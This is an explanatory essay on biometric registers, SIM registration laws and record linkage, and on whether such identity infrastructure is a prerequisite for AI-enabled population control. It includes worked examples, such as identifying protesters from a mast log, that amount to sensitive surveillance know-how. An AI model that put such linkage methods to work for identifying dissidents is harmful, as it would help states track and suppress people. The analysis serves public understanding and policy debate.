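# Identity Infrastructure and AI-Enabled Population Control: Biometric Registers, SIM Registration, Data Retention and the Linking of Records

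## The claim and the terms it depends on

Identity infrastructure is the set of registers, numbers, credentials and legal duties through which a state can tie a record or a device to a particular person. Examples include a national ID number, a fingerprint database and a law requiring phone shops to copy customers' passports. Governments run these systems for ordinary reasons, such as paying pensions, collecting taxes, keeping voter rolls and catching fraud. The same systems can help a government identify people in a crowd, which matters more now that AI systems can process more camera footage, messages and location records than any police force could by hand.

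The argument is that identity infrastructure is a prerequisite for AI-enabled population control, and that anyone who wants to prevent a permanent dictatorship should worry about registers before worrying about AI models. Whether it holds depends partly on facts and partly on which of several claims a person means by it.

In this debate, population control means political control over where people go, whom they meet and what they may do, not control of birth rates. Soldiers have long used the phrase this way. *Instruments of Statecraft*, a history of US counterinsurgency, includes among these measures the registration of all residents, inspection of identity documents, curfews, bans on political meetings and informants in each neighbourhood. In *Biometrically Supported Census Operations as a Population Control Measure in Counterinsurgency* (2011), US Army officer Michael Shrout proposed a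 modern version. He wanted troops in Afghanistan to go through the population taking fingerprints, photographs and iris scans to build what he called "searchable white pages", which would strip insurgents of their anonymity. He listed the abuse of biometric identities among the risks.

### One day, five records

Marta, an invented person, leaves five records on an ordinary Tuesday. A street camera films her walking out of her building at 8:02. Her phone connects to the mast beside the bus stop at 8:10, and she taps a transit card on the number 12 bus at 8:14. During lunch she complains about the mayor on a local forum, under a username, and on the way home she buys groceries with a bank card. Most of these records do not identify her.

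| Record | What it holds | Who could put a name to it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera image | A face and a coat | Someone who knows her, or software with a named photograph of her to compare |
| Phone-mast entry | The numbers of the SIM card and the handset | The phone company, if it recorded her identity when it sold her the SIM |
| Bus card tap | The card's number | Nobody, if she bought the card and topped it up with cash |
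| Forum post | A username and an internet address | Her internet provider, if it still has a log of which customer had that address at that hour |
| Payment | The bank card's number | Her bank, which checked who she was when she opened the account |

Each row is an observation, a record that a person or device was in a certain place, or did a certain thing, at a certain time. Four of the five contain an identifier, a value that stands for a person or device. The camera image contains none until software turns the face into one. Only the payment leads to a name more or less by default. In *Information Technology and Dataveillance* (1988), an early analysis of surveillance through records, the Australian researcher Roger Clarke noted that much of economic life still went on between people who did not identify themselves, for example when they bought bus tickets or paid in cash.

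Linkage means establishing that two records concern the same person, and it does not require a name. If Marta taps the same card at 17:50, the transit company can tell that whoever rode in that morning has probably ridden home, and after a month it can tell roughly where this unknown passenger lives and works. In *Modern Mass Surveillance*, a 2020 post on his blog Schneier on Security, the security specialist Bruce Schneier argued that consistent recognition is what matters most of the time, with or without a real name. He added that such anonymity is fragile, because a single card payment can attach a name to everything the system has already collected about that person.

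Suppose Marta once topped up her transit card with her bank card. The bank card's number is now in both the transit company's records and the bank's. An identifier that appears in two databases is a join key. Anyone with access to both databases can link the records by looking up the number in each, which connects Marta's name to every journey on that transit card, including those she made before the top-up.

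Linking her phone records is harder. The phone company and the bank may have no number in common, in which case nobody can join their files by lookup. If the law makes both of them record her national ID number, they share a join key. Much of what identity infrastructure does is put the same identifier into databases that previously had none in common, for everyone, including people who would never have volunteered it. Data retention laws, which are related, require companies to keep such records for a fixed time, so that the log behind the forum post still exists when somebody asks for it.

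Records can also be linked without a join key. If a certain phone and a certain transit card keep turning up in the same places at the same minutes, they probably belong to one person. This inference can be wrong, and until recently making it took an analyst's time. One of the main disputes is how well machines can now do this for millions of people at once.

### Faces, and matching the wrong person

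The camera image needs a different procedure because two photographs of Marta never produce exactly the same data, so software has to judge how similar they are. It can do this in two ways, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests separately, as Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) explains. Verification compares one face with one other, as when an airport gate checks that a traveller looks like the photograph in the passport. Identification compares an unknown person's face with every face in a database of named records, called the gallery, to find out who the person is.

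Verification requires Marta to claim an identity. Identification requires nothing from her, so it is the procedure that matters for tracking, but it works only if she is already in the gallery. If she is not, software that returns its most similar candidate will return the wrong person. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)? (2025)* proposes a way to detect such cases, with the aim of preventing wrongful arrests.

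A false match occurs when software wrongly identifies two people as the same person. Patrick Grother, who ran NIST's face recognition tests, told the government-technology magazine GCN (2018) that no single percentage can express an algorithm's accuracy. Testers plot the false match rate against the rate of the opposite error, in which the software fails to recognise that two samples come from the same person. Making the software stricter lowers the first rate and raises the second.

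False matches also increase as the gallery grows. For small rates, according to NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* (2022), the chance that a search wrongly returns somebody is about the false match rate multiplied by the number of people in the gallery. (Where the rate differs between demographic groups, one multiplies group by group and adds the results.) If software confuses two strangers once in a million comparisons, searching a gallery of 100,000 for a person who is not in it would return someone about one time in ten. With ten million people in the gallery, the same arithmetic gives about ten wrong candidates per search. Some algorithms follow this pattern closely and others do not, but a state that wants to recognise everybody has to account for it, because its gallery must contain everybody.

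### Three claims in one

Authoritarian lock-in is a situation in which the forces that ended earlier authoritarian governments can no longer remove the one in power. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists three such forces: competition from other states, resistance at home and the trouble regimes have in replacing a leader. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) uses "lock-in" more broadly, for any case in which uncertainty about some important feature of the long-run future falls sharply and permanently.

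With that definition in place, the thesis about identity infrastructure comes apart into three claims of very different strength:

- (a) The cost claim: identity infrastructure makes AI tracking of people cheaper.
- (b) The necessity claim: AI tracking of a whole population is impossible without identity infrastructure.
- (c) The prevention claim: limiting identity infrastructure would prevent authoritarian lock-in more effectively than limiting AI models.

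A lookup with a join key plainly takes less work than an inference from time and place. It is still unclear how much less, and whether the difference will matter as inference gets easier, so the claim could be true but unimportant.

The necessity claim is about watching everyone, so one government that tracked its whole population without registers would refute it. Clarke separated personal surveillance, which targets someone already identified and usually for a specific reason, from mass surveillance, which watches large groups to find the individuals who belong to some class of interest. The claim does not cover personal surveillance. Detectives followed individual suspects long before anyone had a database, and nobody disputes that they could do it again with AI.

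Clarke also gave an early version of it. He argued that a state that wanted a file on every citizen no longer needed one central data bank, only a range of separate systems holding personal data, a network connecting them, and data "identified consistently" across them. In 1988 he judged that the first two already existed but the third did not, because organisations still had such trouble telling people apart by name, date of birth and assorted account numbers. In *Human Identification in Information Systems* (Clarke 1994), he argued that somebody has to establish and maintain an identification scheme to associate data reliably with particular people. A state that did not need reliable links, only a rough picture of its citizens, might manage with less.

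The prevention claim does not follow from the necessity claim, although the two are often made together. House fires need oxygen, but people don't prevent them by removing it. Getting from necessity to prevention requires showing that tracking does much to keep such regimes in power, that someone can limit registers in the countries where it matters, and that the limits would outlast a change of government. It also requires comparing this approach with the prospects for limiting models. The prevention claim could be true even if the necessity claim is false. If tracking without registers were possible but so expensive or error-prone that few governments could sustain it, limiting registers might still be the better policy.

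### Two intuitions about what control requires

People who find the necessity claim obvious tend to think of the state as having to learn to see its population. *Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the political scientist James C. Scott, gave this idea its standard form. Scott began by asking why states have so often been at odds with people who move around, such as nomads, vagrants and runaway slaves. He came to think that the trouble was legibility, the degree to which a society is arranged so that officials can read it. The premodern state knew little about its subjects' wealth, land or whereabouts, or even who they were. Permanent surnames, land surveys, standard weights and population registers all helped to change this by replacing local custom with uniform systems that a distant official could understand.

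In Scott's account, officials first settle on common units, such as a fixed form of surname or a category of employment. They then sort and count everyone under those units. Finally, they combine the counts into facts that nobody at the local level had known, for instance how tuberculosis patients are distributed by income and district. A state that cannot count and locate its people can still act on them, but crudely, and often through local guides with their own interests.

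Scott argues that legibility amplifies whatever a state sets out to do. It makes vaccination campaigns possible, and it also allowed Amsterdam's statistics office, under Nazi occupation, to draw a map in May 1941 on which each dot stood for ten Jews. In his account, the worst episodes of social engineering needed four things together: a legible society, an ideology of total planning, an authoritarian state prepared to use force, and a civil society too weak to resist. Legibility is thus necessary for such disasters but far from sufficient. The necessity claim has the same structure, though Scott was writing about villages, forests and planned cities, and more about grand schemes than about watching individuals.

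He also observed that the facts in state records are typically static. A population register gives Marta's address but can't show that she was on the number 12 bus at 8:14, while the transit company's log shows that someone was on the bus but not who. On the view derived from Scott, a government needs both kinds of record. Even with a million cameras, a government without a register would be unable to identify many of the people they recorded.

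The contrary intuition starts from the same scattered records. In the 1960s, when the US government was considering a national data centre, Representative Frank Horton argued that Americans owed much of their privacy to the fact that information about them lay "in little bits and pieces", too dispersed for anyone to retrieve. Clarke quotes him with approval for seeing this early. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), written during a contract dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic's chief executive argued that powerful AI can "assemble this scattered, individually innocuous data into a comprehensive picture" of anyone's life. His example was the detailed records of movements, web browsing and associations that the US government can buy without a warrant. He did not mention registers, so the stronger reading, that AI needs no register at all,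 goes beyond what he wrote.

*Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, by Barez, Friend and colleagues, also traces the danger to AI. It lists four features of machine-learning systems (the volume of data they take in, the opacity of their inferences, their automated predictions and their speed) but does not include identity registers.

The disagreement is about Clarke's third condition, consistent identification. If Scott's picture carries over to AI, somebody has to impose that consistency in advance by issuing numbers and obliging people to use them. Otherwise, a capable model can establish it afterwards from the records themselves, by working out that one woman carries the phone, taps the bus card and writes the forum posts, and then taking her name from the first payment she makes. Doing that for Marta alone would not settle the disagreement, because a government that wanted to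 control a country of forty million would have to do it for nearly everyone, with few enough mix-ups between people for the police to act on the results.

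## Biometric registers: one record for each person

A government that wants to impose consistent identification in advance has to give each person exactly one number. Names and dates of birth can't ensure this in a large country, because many people share them and anyone can give false ones. Fingerprints, irises and faces are much harder to swap, so a biometric register stores measurements of them alongside each person's name and number.

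The largest biometric register is India's Aadhaar, which the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) has run since 2010. It began as a welfare project. John Daugman wrote in *600 million citizens of India are now enrolled with biometric ID* (2014) that hundreds of millions of Indians had no official identity document, others had several, and some states had far more names on their food ration lists than residents. Daugman invented automatic iris recognition and worked for a company that sold it, so he was not neutral, but he explains the mechanism clearly.

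### From a fingertip to a number

Suppose Marta enrols in a register built like Aadhaar. An operator types in her name, address, age and gender, photographs her face, and scans ten fingers and both irises. Software checks the quality of each scan so that the operator can repeat a bad one. *Role of Biometric Technology in Aadhaar Enrollment*, a January 2012 report by UIDAI, states that capturing the biometrics took a little over three minutes per person in UIDAI's 2010 trials in rural India.

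The system then turns each scan into a biometric template, a numerical summary that software can compare with others. In Daugman's method, an infrared camera photographs the iris, and the software runs small wave-shaped filters over each patch of its texture. For every patch, it uses two bits to record which quarter of a cycle the response falls into. Repeating this across the iris and at several scales gives a code of 1,024 bytes. To compare two irises, the software calculates the fraction of bits that differ. Codes from different eyes differ in about half their bits. Two scans of the same eye agree much more closely but almost never perfectly, so the designers have to choose a threshold and treat any smaller difference as a match.

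The software then checks for duplicates by comparing Marta's templates with those of everyone already in the register. If it finds no match, UIDAI issues her a 12-digit number. If it finds one, a reviewer decides whether she has enrolled before.

Later she uses the number to prove who she is. At a bank, for example, she gives the number and puts a finger on a reader, and the system compares her print only with the template stored under that number. Under UIDAI's *Aadhaar (Authentication and Offline Verification) Regulations, 2021*, the bank must log the request and the response, and this log may include her full Aadhaar number. The agency that relays the request keeps its own log for two years. That log names the bank, but the regulations bar the agency from retaining her number. A population register holds a static address, and these logs, which are already linked to her identity, add where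 and when she proved who she was.

Every later step depends on the duplicate search. Without it, Marta could enrol twice under two names, and an official who looked up one number would miss whatever her bank or clinic had filed under the other. The search ties her to a single number, so any two databases that hold it can be joined without mixing people up, unless the state deliberately gives each agency a different number for her. Deduplication gives a state the consistent identification that Clarke found missing in 1988. UIDAI argues that documents alone are not enough because only biometrics can "catch a person who is disclaiming his real identity".

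### The arithmetic of duplicates

The software has to compare each new person with everyone already enrolled. The last of N people needs N − 1 comparisons, and the total for all N is N(N − 1)/2. For 100 million people, that is about 5 × 10¹⁵ comparisons. If the software wrongly matches two different people once in a trillion comparisons, a false match rate of 10⁻¹², it will still produce about 5,000 false matches. Doubling the number of people would produce about four times as many false matches.

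Speed is the easier problem. In 2014, with 600 million people enrolled and a million more joining each day, Aadhaar had to compare 600 trillion pairs of people daily. According to Daugman, a single processor core can compare several million iris codes per second. At five million per second, about 1,400 cores running around the clock could do this using one eye per person.

Errors are harder, partly because a pilot study can't reveal them. UIDAI tested its matching on 40,000 people before the launch and concluded that irises and ten fingerprints together would be adequate for the whole country. Forty thousand people make 800 million pairs, so a false match rate of one in a billion would probably have produced one false match or none. Across 1.2 billion people, the same rate would produce about 720 million false matches.

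UIDAI took a better measurement once the register held 84 million people. It searched for 4 million of them among the rest and found 2,309 false duplicates, a rate of 0.057% per search. UIDAI treated this as a staffing question. At a million enrolments a day, reviewers would have to examine about 570 cases daily.

In *Flaws in the UIDAI Process* (2016), Hans Verghese Mathews, a mathematician at the Centre for Internet and Society in Bengaluru, drew a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same test. He divided the 0.057% by 84 million to get the chance of a false match in a single comparison, roughly 7 in a trillion, then multiplied that by the number of pairs in the full population. For 1.2 billion people, he expected about 4.9 million false matches involving some 9.9 million people, or one resident in 121.

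| People enrolled | Comparisons | False matches at 1 in a trillion | False matches at the rate Mathews derived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5 × 10¹¹ | about 0.5 | about 3 |
| 100 million | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 5,000 | about 34,000 |
| 1.2 billion | 7.2 × 10¹⁷ | 720,000 | about 4.9 million |

UIDAI replied in *Erring on Aadhaar* (2016) that Mathews had made serious mathematical errors, had ignored how the process operates, and was describing a problem that did not exist. The operational objection is partly sound, because UIDAI ran three matching systems from competing suppliers. Slides by its head of technology, Srikanth Nadhamuni, in *Measurement of Very Large Scale Biometric Systems*, give an example of a false duplicate in which one system matched the person and the other two did not. Such a disagreement gives a reviewer good reason to let the person through. But Mathews's multiplication is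 standard if comparisons are independent and the error rate stays constant, and on those assumptions the reviewers' work grows with the register. With 1.2 billion people enrolled, they would have to examine more than 8,000 cases per million newcomers, not 570. Both sides were probably partly right, since false matches become common but few people lose their number over them as long as the reviewers are careful.

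The system can also fail to detect that someone has enrolled twice. UIDAI tested it on about 32,000 known duplicates and reported that it missed 11, a detection rate of 99.965% (UIDAI, 2012). Since about one enrolment in 200 was a repeat, UIDAI expected only a few thousand duplicate numbers in the whole country.

Aadhaar can only achieve these rates by combining several body parts. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) calculates that scanning one iris, with a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, would match a newcomer to 10,000 strangers in a register of a billion people. Mathews derived a rate more than a million times lower for fingers and irises combined.

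Small registers also make many errors if they depend on a single weak biometric. *Janus* (2023), a design for registering recipients of humanitarian aid, gives the chance of wrongly treating a new person as a duplicate as 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is the false match rate and N is the number of people enrolled. If p is one in 10,000 and 10,000 people are enrolled, the chance is 63%, and each mistake can deny somebody aid. *BioBind* (2026), a cryptographic enrolment scheme, tested face recognition with only 1,645 people enrolled, and at its original threshold the software flagged 83% of newcomers as duplicates. A threshold strict enough for a million people would have missed more than 60% of those who enrolled twice. The scheme used compressed face templates, and the best commercial algorithms are far more accurate, but the result helps explain why Aadhaar relies on fingerprints and irises to establish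 that a person is new.

### From verification to face search

Searching a register for duplicates uses the same procedure that a police officer needs to identify a fingerprint on a window. A register that removes duplicates is therefore a gallery that can be searched to identify people from its first day, even if the government built it only to check claims at ration shops. The two uses differ in who may submit a search and what the law lets them do with the result. Privacy researchers call the gradual spread of a system to purposes its founders did not announce function creep, or mission creep.

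Irises are of limited use for searching street footage. Daugman notes that the texture of a dark iris barely shows in visible light, which is why iris cameras use infrared. Faces are visible in ordinary footage, and Aadhaar, like most ID systems, holds a photograph of everyone enrolled. Whether that photograph is enough to identify a stranger depends on how accurate face search is across millions of photographs.

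NIST tests face search on a mugshot gallery of 12 million people. The best algorithm in its February 2023 results found the right person in 99.88% of searches (Biometric Update, *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*). By July 2024, the leading systems missed the right person in 0.10% to 0.15% of searches and raised a false alarm in 0.1% (ID Tech, *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art*, 2024). IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier, announced that in the newest results, from August 2026, it ranked first in searches of the 12 million mugshots and had cut its errors on visa and border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. The announcement includes no error rates, so the 2024 figures are a slightly pessimistic guide to what is possible now.

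Searching is also fast. ROC (2025), an American supplier, reported searching 12 million faces in 1.45 seconds. If search time grows in proportion to the number of faces, searching 1.2 billion would take about two and a half minutes on the same equipment, and a government could shorten that by buying more.

All of this assumes good photographs. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributed the very low error rates to images of cooperative people taken with an attendant present, and found that accuracy declines as images get worse. In NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), the remaining errors came mostly from ageing, injury and poor images. For at least 5% of images, the similarity scores could not distinguish the right person from a wrong one, so a human examiner would have to decide.

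A camera above a bus stop usually takes worse pictures than a border officer does. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) tested ways of telling whether the person in a photograph is in the gallery. Image quality affected the results more than the make-up of the gallery did, and a fixed threshold did not work reliably as quality changed. Checking whether different matching programs agree on the same person requires no threshold, and this method did as well or better in nearly all the degraded cases. However, the tests used good photographs that had been artificially blurred and damaged, and the paper left open whether quality would still matter more than the gallery's make-up in a much larger gallery.

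Gallery size affects accuracy by itself. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reviews tests with between 1,000 and 64,000 people in which accuracy fell roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of gallery size, so each tenfold increase lowered accuracy by about the same amount. Adding strangers to the gallery does not change a person's similarity to their own photograph, but it makes the best lookalike among the strangers more similar to that person.

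A national register has one advantage over a police database, which may not include the person on camera. If nearly everyone is enrolled, that person is nearly always in the register, and a lookalike has to match the image better than the person's own record to be ranked first. Universal enrolment therefore removes a common cause of false matches, though it also adds lookalikes. Going by the 2024 figures, a state could probably name nearly anyone in its register from a passport-quality image. A blurred image would often produce only a short list, and an officer would need other evidence, such as a phone record, to choose from it.

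### Coverage, and what a court could limit

Aadhaar reached this scale quickly. By the end of 2011, UIDAI had 36,000 enrolment stations and 87,000 certified operators, and had issued about 100 million numbers. Enrolment stood at 600 million in May 2014 and passed a billion by the spring of 2016, when, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID helps India's national identity program register one billion citizens*, UIDAI was verifying people more than four million times a day. The first billion enrolments took between five and six years, so the University of Cambridge's *Major International Deployments of the Iris Recognition Algorithms* is too generous in estimating that India enrolled its entire population of 1.25 billion within three. The pace was still remarkable for a country where, in Daugman's account, one person in 12 had a bank card and 4.2% had a passport.

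Aadhaar's uses grew along with its enrolment. A Center for Global Development paper by Zelazny listed the programme's aims as better public services, less fraud, sounder voting and improved security, so its supporters were thinking beyond rations from early on. Section 57 of the Aadhaar Act of 2016 also let private companies use the number to check their customers. India's Supreme Court struck the section down in September 2018, calling it "susceptible to misuse". According to *Government Amends Norms to Restore Aadhaar Verification Process for Private Entities*, by the law firm King Stubb & Kasiva, only government bodies and organisations acting under a specific law could use Aadhaar authentication after the ruling.

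The restriction lasted a little over six years. In January 2025 the government amended its rules so that private bodies can again use Aadhaar authentication if officials approve their proposal, as ThePrint's *Govt amends norms to restore Aadhaar verification process for private entities* (2025) reported. The Digital India notice *Notification of Aadhaar Authentication for Good Governance* (2025) presented the change as a gain for transparency and inclusivity. The legal commentary *Aadhaar Authentication for Private Entities*, published on Mondaq, found the approval criteria ambiguous. The section the court had struck down governed who could query the register and did not concern the templates and photographs stored in it. The government needed only new rules to let private bodies use the register again.

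Coverage elsewhere is less complete but also growing. The World Bank estimates that just over 800 million people lack official proof of identity, down from 850 million in 2021. Roughly nine people in ten therefore have some proof, though not necessarily biometric. According to UN ESCAP's *Global Progress in Identification*, 2.9 billion people have no digital ID they can use online. The Cambridge list counted at least 1.5 billion people in iris registers by early 2018, mostly in India. Indonesia, Mexico and several Gulf states were building their own registers. The Atlantic Council's *Biometrics and digital identity in Africa* (2025) found at least one biometric system in 49 African countries. Thirty-five of the continent's 54 countries use biometrics in elections, and foreign firms dominate the supply. Some governments also require a fingerprint before a phone company may activate a SIM card.

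### What the registers deliver, and whom they fail

Governments mostly justify these systems by the money and time they save. In India, by Daugman's account, more than half of the $60 billion a year spent on social programmes never reached the poor, and Nadhamuni blamed corrupt officials and middlemen. That figure measures the loss, not how much of it Aadhaar prevented. A unique number stops one person from drawing rations under five names, but it doesn't stop a shopkeeper from giving a genuine customer four kilos of rice and recording five.

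Other benefits are more direct. Daugman reported that 56,000 homeless people in Delhi had applied for Aadhaar to open bank accounts and stop losing their savings to thieves while they slept. UN agencies have used iris scans to deliver aid to Syrian refugees in Jordan, and UN ESCAP credits Thailand's linking of IDs to bank accounts with getting emergency aid out quickly. The World Bank cites Uruguay, where one login gives access to more than 190 digital services. In slides citing World Bank data, Marie Eichholtzer gives a projection that Ethiopia's Fayda ID could cut the time needed for banking, telecom and notary transactions by nearly half. Overall, the evidence for convenience is good, but there is less evidence for large savings from reducing fraud.

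Manual labour wears down fingerprints, which is largely why UIDAI added irises. According to Nadhamuni's slides, 2.9% of people have poor fingerprints, and 0.14% have neither usable fingerprints nor usable irises, which would be about 1.7 million people in a country of 1.2 billion. UIDAI's policy was to enrol this last group anyway and check them by hand. Blinking or looking away during an iris scan also causes errors. In NIST's *IREX 10*, a continuing test of iris search, discarding the worst 1% of searches cut the number of misses by almost 20%.

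Verification fails more people than enrolment does, because it happens repeatedly, in places with cheap readers and no trained operator. UIDAI slides on authentication put wrongful refusals below 1% when people use their two best fingers and below 2.5% when they use one, but these rates apply to only 98.2% of the population. At four million checks a day, a 1% rate would mean 40,000 wrongful refusals a day. For someone collecting rations, a refusal could mean a second trip or going without. *Aadhaar Failures*, a note in India's Economic and Political Weekly, says the system has become a hurdle to benefits that people were already receiving, and that the scale is hard to establish because the government releases little data.

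Operators can also corrupt the register. Nadhamuni puts 40% of suspected duplicates in a category that covers operators using their own fingers or eyes to help residents through enrolment and records that mix several people. According to an answer in the Parliament of India, UIDAI responded by fining registrars ten times their payment per enrolment, making operators log in with their own biometrics and having staff review every enrolment by hand. India's state auditor, CAG (2021), still devoted a section of its report to multiple Aadhaar numbers. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* raises the possibility that fraudsters could use artificial templates to enrol people who do not exist. The duplicate search would not stop them, since an invented iris matches nobody. Leaks of biometric records are harder to repair than other leaks, because nobody can replace Marta's fingerprints the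 way a bank replaces a stolen card number.

Global Voices' *Digital ID systems in Africa* (2025) reports that African governments mostly built their biometric databases before they had data protection or cybersecurity laws. *Biometric Digital-ID in Africa*, a ten-country study by the African Digital Rights Network published by the Institute of Development Studies, found that disability, illiteracy and the cost of mobile data, phone access or charging a phone kept already marginalised people from registering. Others stayed away because they feared leaks or distrusted their government. According to Biometric Update's *African digital ID systems need better governance by stronger independent bodies*, the study found mission creep and exclusion, to varying degrees, in every country it covered.

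Tony Roberts, a researcher at the institute, told allAfrica that education, healthcare and the vote are "rapidly becoming conditional on enrolment" (*Millions of Africans Locked Out of Services*, 2025). Most of this exclusion is accidental, and a government that wanted to prevent it could keep a paper alternative. But when services depend on enrolment, a hostile official could also cut off a particular person by suspending her ID number, without finding her, arresting her or telling her why.

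## SIM registration: tying a phone to a named person

A biometric register records a person's face, fingerprints and address, but not where they went today. Their phone company has that information because it must locate their phone to connect it. A SIM registration law links the two sets of records by requiring the company to record a customer's identity before activating a mobile number.

### The numbers in a phone

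The SIM card stores a subscriber number of up to 15 digits, the IMSI (international mobile subscriber identity). Its first digits identify the country and the phone company, so a foreign SIM is easy to spot. The handset has a separate serial number, the IMEI (international mobile equipment identity), which stays the same when the owner changes SIMs. Marta's telephone number is a third identifier. The phone company keeps a table that pairs it with her IMSI, so if she loses her SIM, she can buy a replacement and keep her old number.

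When Marta switches her phone on, the company must check that the SIM has a valid subscription. The phone sends its subscriber number, or a temporary stand-in that the company can convert back, and the company can ask for the handset number too. The newest networks encrypt the subscriber number on its way to the mast, which hides it from eavesdroppers but not from the company. The network must then track roughly where the phone is so that it can deliver incoming calls. An idle phone contacts the network when it leaves a group of neighbouring masts, and at intervals even if it doesn't move. Whenever an app fetches messages in the background, the phone connects to one mast, and the company can log the time, the mast and both numbers. In a city centre, that record may place her within a few hundred metres.

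Phone companies usually know the names of customers on monthly contracts because they bill them. Registration laws are mainly aimed at prepaid customers, who could otherwise buy a SIM and credit with cash without the company needing to know anything about them. Prepaid cards made up 72% of mobile subscriptions at the end of 2020, according to *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIMs* by GSMA, the phone companies' trade association.

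### A mast log from a protest

Suppose the police obtain a list of the 20,000 SIMs, including Marta's, logged by the masts around a square during an afternoon protest. The list includes shop staff, residents and people on passing buses, and it omits protesters who left their phones at home. The police can remove many of the bystanders by striking out SIMs that are there every afternoon.

The first case is a country with no registration law and the same split between prepaid and contract customers as the world had in 2020. About 5,600 of the SIMs are on contracts and already have names attached. The other 14,400 do not. If the phone company has kept the older logs, the police can still work out which of these SIMs were at last month's protest, which ones call each other, and which street each is on at night. Getting a name is slower. An officer might find a top-up paid for by bank card, or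 question someone the SIM's user often calls. If Marta bought a new SIM for the protest but put it in her usual phone, the handset number links it to her old one. Identifying all 14,400 at an hour each would take eight officers a year, so the police would probably pursue a few dozen organisers and leave the rest alone.

If the law requires paper registration, the phone company has a form and a photocopied identity card for each prepaid SIM. The police can get a name for nearly every number as fast as clerks can find the forms. But the shops that sold the SIMs couldn't check the documents, so some of the names belong to other people or are made up. If one form in ten is false, 1,440 of the prepaid names are wrong, and the police can't tell which without investigating. Officers who went straight from the list to people's doors would arrest some people who had never been near the square.

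A biometric rule removes most of that work. The shop checks the buyer's fingerprint or face against the national register, so the company's record contains a verified ID number. The police can then look up the whole list in the register and have 20,000 names, photographs and addresses within minutes. Other files use the same ID number, so an official would need only the payroll to find out which people in the square worked for the government. Officials can also start with an organiser's name and find every number she holds and every place those phones have been.

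The list also makes the cameras more useful. Searching for one face among 40 million people, at a false match rate of one in a million, would return about 40 wrong matches. Searching only the 20,000 people whose phones were nearby would return a wrong match about once in 50 searches. An image too poor to search against the whole register may therefore be enough to pick out one person from the mast log.

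All three countries can find Marta if they look for her in particular. Registration reduces the work of finding everyone else, but whether it is necessary depends on whether software could do those 14,400 hours of work without a register.

### How far the laws have spread

GSMA's *Mandatory 'real name' registration by prepaid SIM card users* counted around 90 countries with a registration law in 2016. GSMA's count had reached about 160 by the end of 2020, and the technology-review site Comparitech found just over 160 in its 2024/25 survey. The number of countries has been fairly stable for several years, but the demands on customers have grown. Comparitech counted 17 countries collecting biometric data for SIM registration in early 2020 (Biometric Update, *Comparitech report shows 17 countries collecting biometric data for SIM card registration*) and just over 35 five years later.

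Few governments have rejected or withdrawn SIM registration rules. GSMA reports that the UK, the US and the Czech Republic considered registration and decided that the loopholes and practical difficulties outweighed the benefits. Mauritius introduced a rule in 2023 and withdrew it in December 2024, and its phone companies had to delete the photographs they had collected.

Indonesia has one of the strictest new rules. Under Regulation No. 7 of 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Indonesia mandates biometric SIM registration*, a prepaid SIM stays inactive until the buyer gives a national ID number and passes a biometric check. Each person may hold up to three numbers per phone company, and existing customers who registered by hand must register again. Anyone under 17 registers with the identity and biometrics of the head of the household. In the protest example, police looking up a 16-year-old's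 phone would find it registered to her father.

Indonesia's government introduced biometric SIM registration to reduce fraud. *The New Era of SIM Registration*, a blog post by IrisGuard, a company that sells iris scanners, gives the official figures of 310 million numbers in circulation for about 220 million adults, and losses of about $279 million. It gives 1 July 2026 as the start of mandatory registration for new customers. Kuniawan (2026), in *Indonesia's biometric SIM registration rules spark data-protection concerns*, reported that digital rights advocates objected because Indonesia had still not issued the rules needed to apply its data protection law.

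Since the start of 2025, Russia has required foreigners, but not its own citizens, to provide biometrics when they buy a SIM, according to Comparitech. Foreigners are the least likely to be in a national population register, so buying a SIM may itself create their biometric record.

India instead searched the photographs that phone companies already held. Its software, ASTR, compares customers' photographs to find the same face under several names, and people with more than the nine lines the law allows. Biometric Update's *Pushback against SIM registration in Philippines as India adds facial recognition checks* reported in 2023 that officials in Mewat, a district of Haryana, had used it to cut off 428,000 of 1.67 million active SIMs, about one in four.

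This search applies the Aadhaar register's duplicate check to phone records. Even at a false match rate of one in a billion, comparing 1.67 million photographs with one another would produce about 1,400 false pairs. Two innocent people who look alike would appear in the results as one person suspected of fraud under two names, so it matters a great deal what officials check before they disconnect anyone. The Indian news site Medianama asked the telecoms department how it notified customers and how long it kept the data, but had received no reply when Biometric Update published its report.

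### Mexico's three attempts

Mexico introduced its first SIM register in 2009. Data from it leaked and went on sale, and the country repealed it three years later. *Liberty vs Security* (Bell, 2020) reports that the campaign group Privacy International found the register had reduced neither crime nor the share of crimes going unprosecuted. In 2021 Congress approved a second register, which would have held customers' biometrics in a database under the telecoms regulator. The Supreme Court struck it down in April 2022, before it began operating, because it intruded disproportionately on privacy.

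The third design avoids both a central database and stored fingerprints. Customers link each number to their CURP, the code that identifies every person in Mexico's population registry, and the phone companies keep the records. According to the law firm ECIJA, the rules allow biometrics only for a live check that a customer who registers remotely matches her identity document. Mexico is also introducing a compulsory national ID based on faces, fingerprints and irises. This is a separate programme, although OECD's *Mexico's Mandatory Biometric ID Rollout Raises Privacy and Rights Concerns* treats the two as one. Both use the CURP, so a phone company's file on Marta could be linked to a record of her fingerprints even though the company doesn't store them.

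Mexico's deadline for registering mobile lines was 30 June 2026, after which unlinked lines would work only for emergencies. A few days before the deadline, more than half of all numbers were still unregistered, according to Telecompaper's *Mexico's CRT confirms extension of mobile line registration deadline*. The regulator replaced it with dates between 15 August and 31 December, set by the last digit of the number. Contract customers did not have to register because the regulator counted them as already identified, El Financiero's *Registro de líneas móviles en México* (2026) reported. Some learned from a text message that their lines had been linked. *Hola, tu línea ya está vinculada a tu CURP* (Gutiérrez, 2026) described customers who complained that their phone companies had done this without asking.

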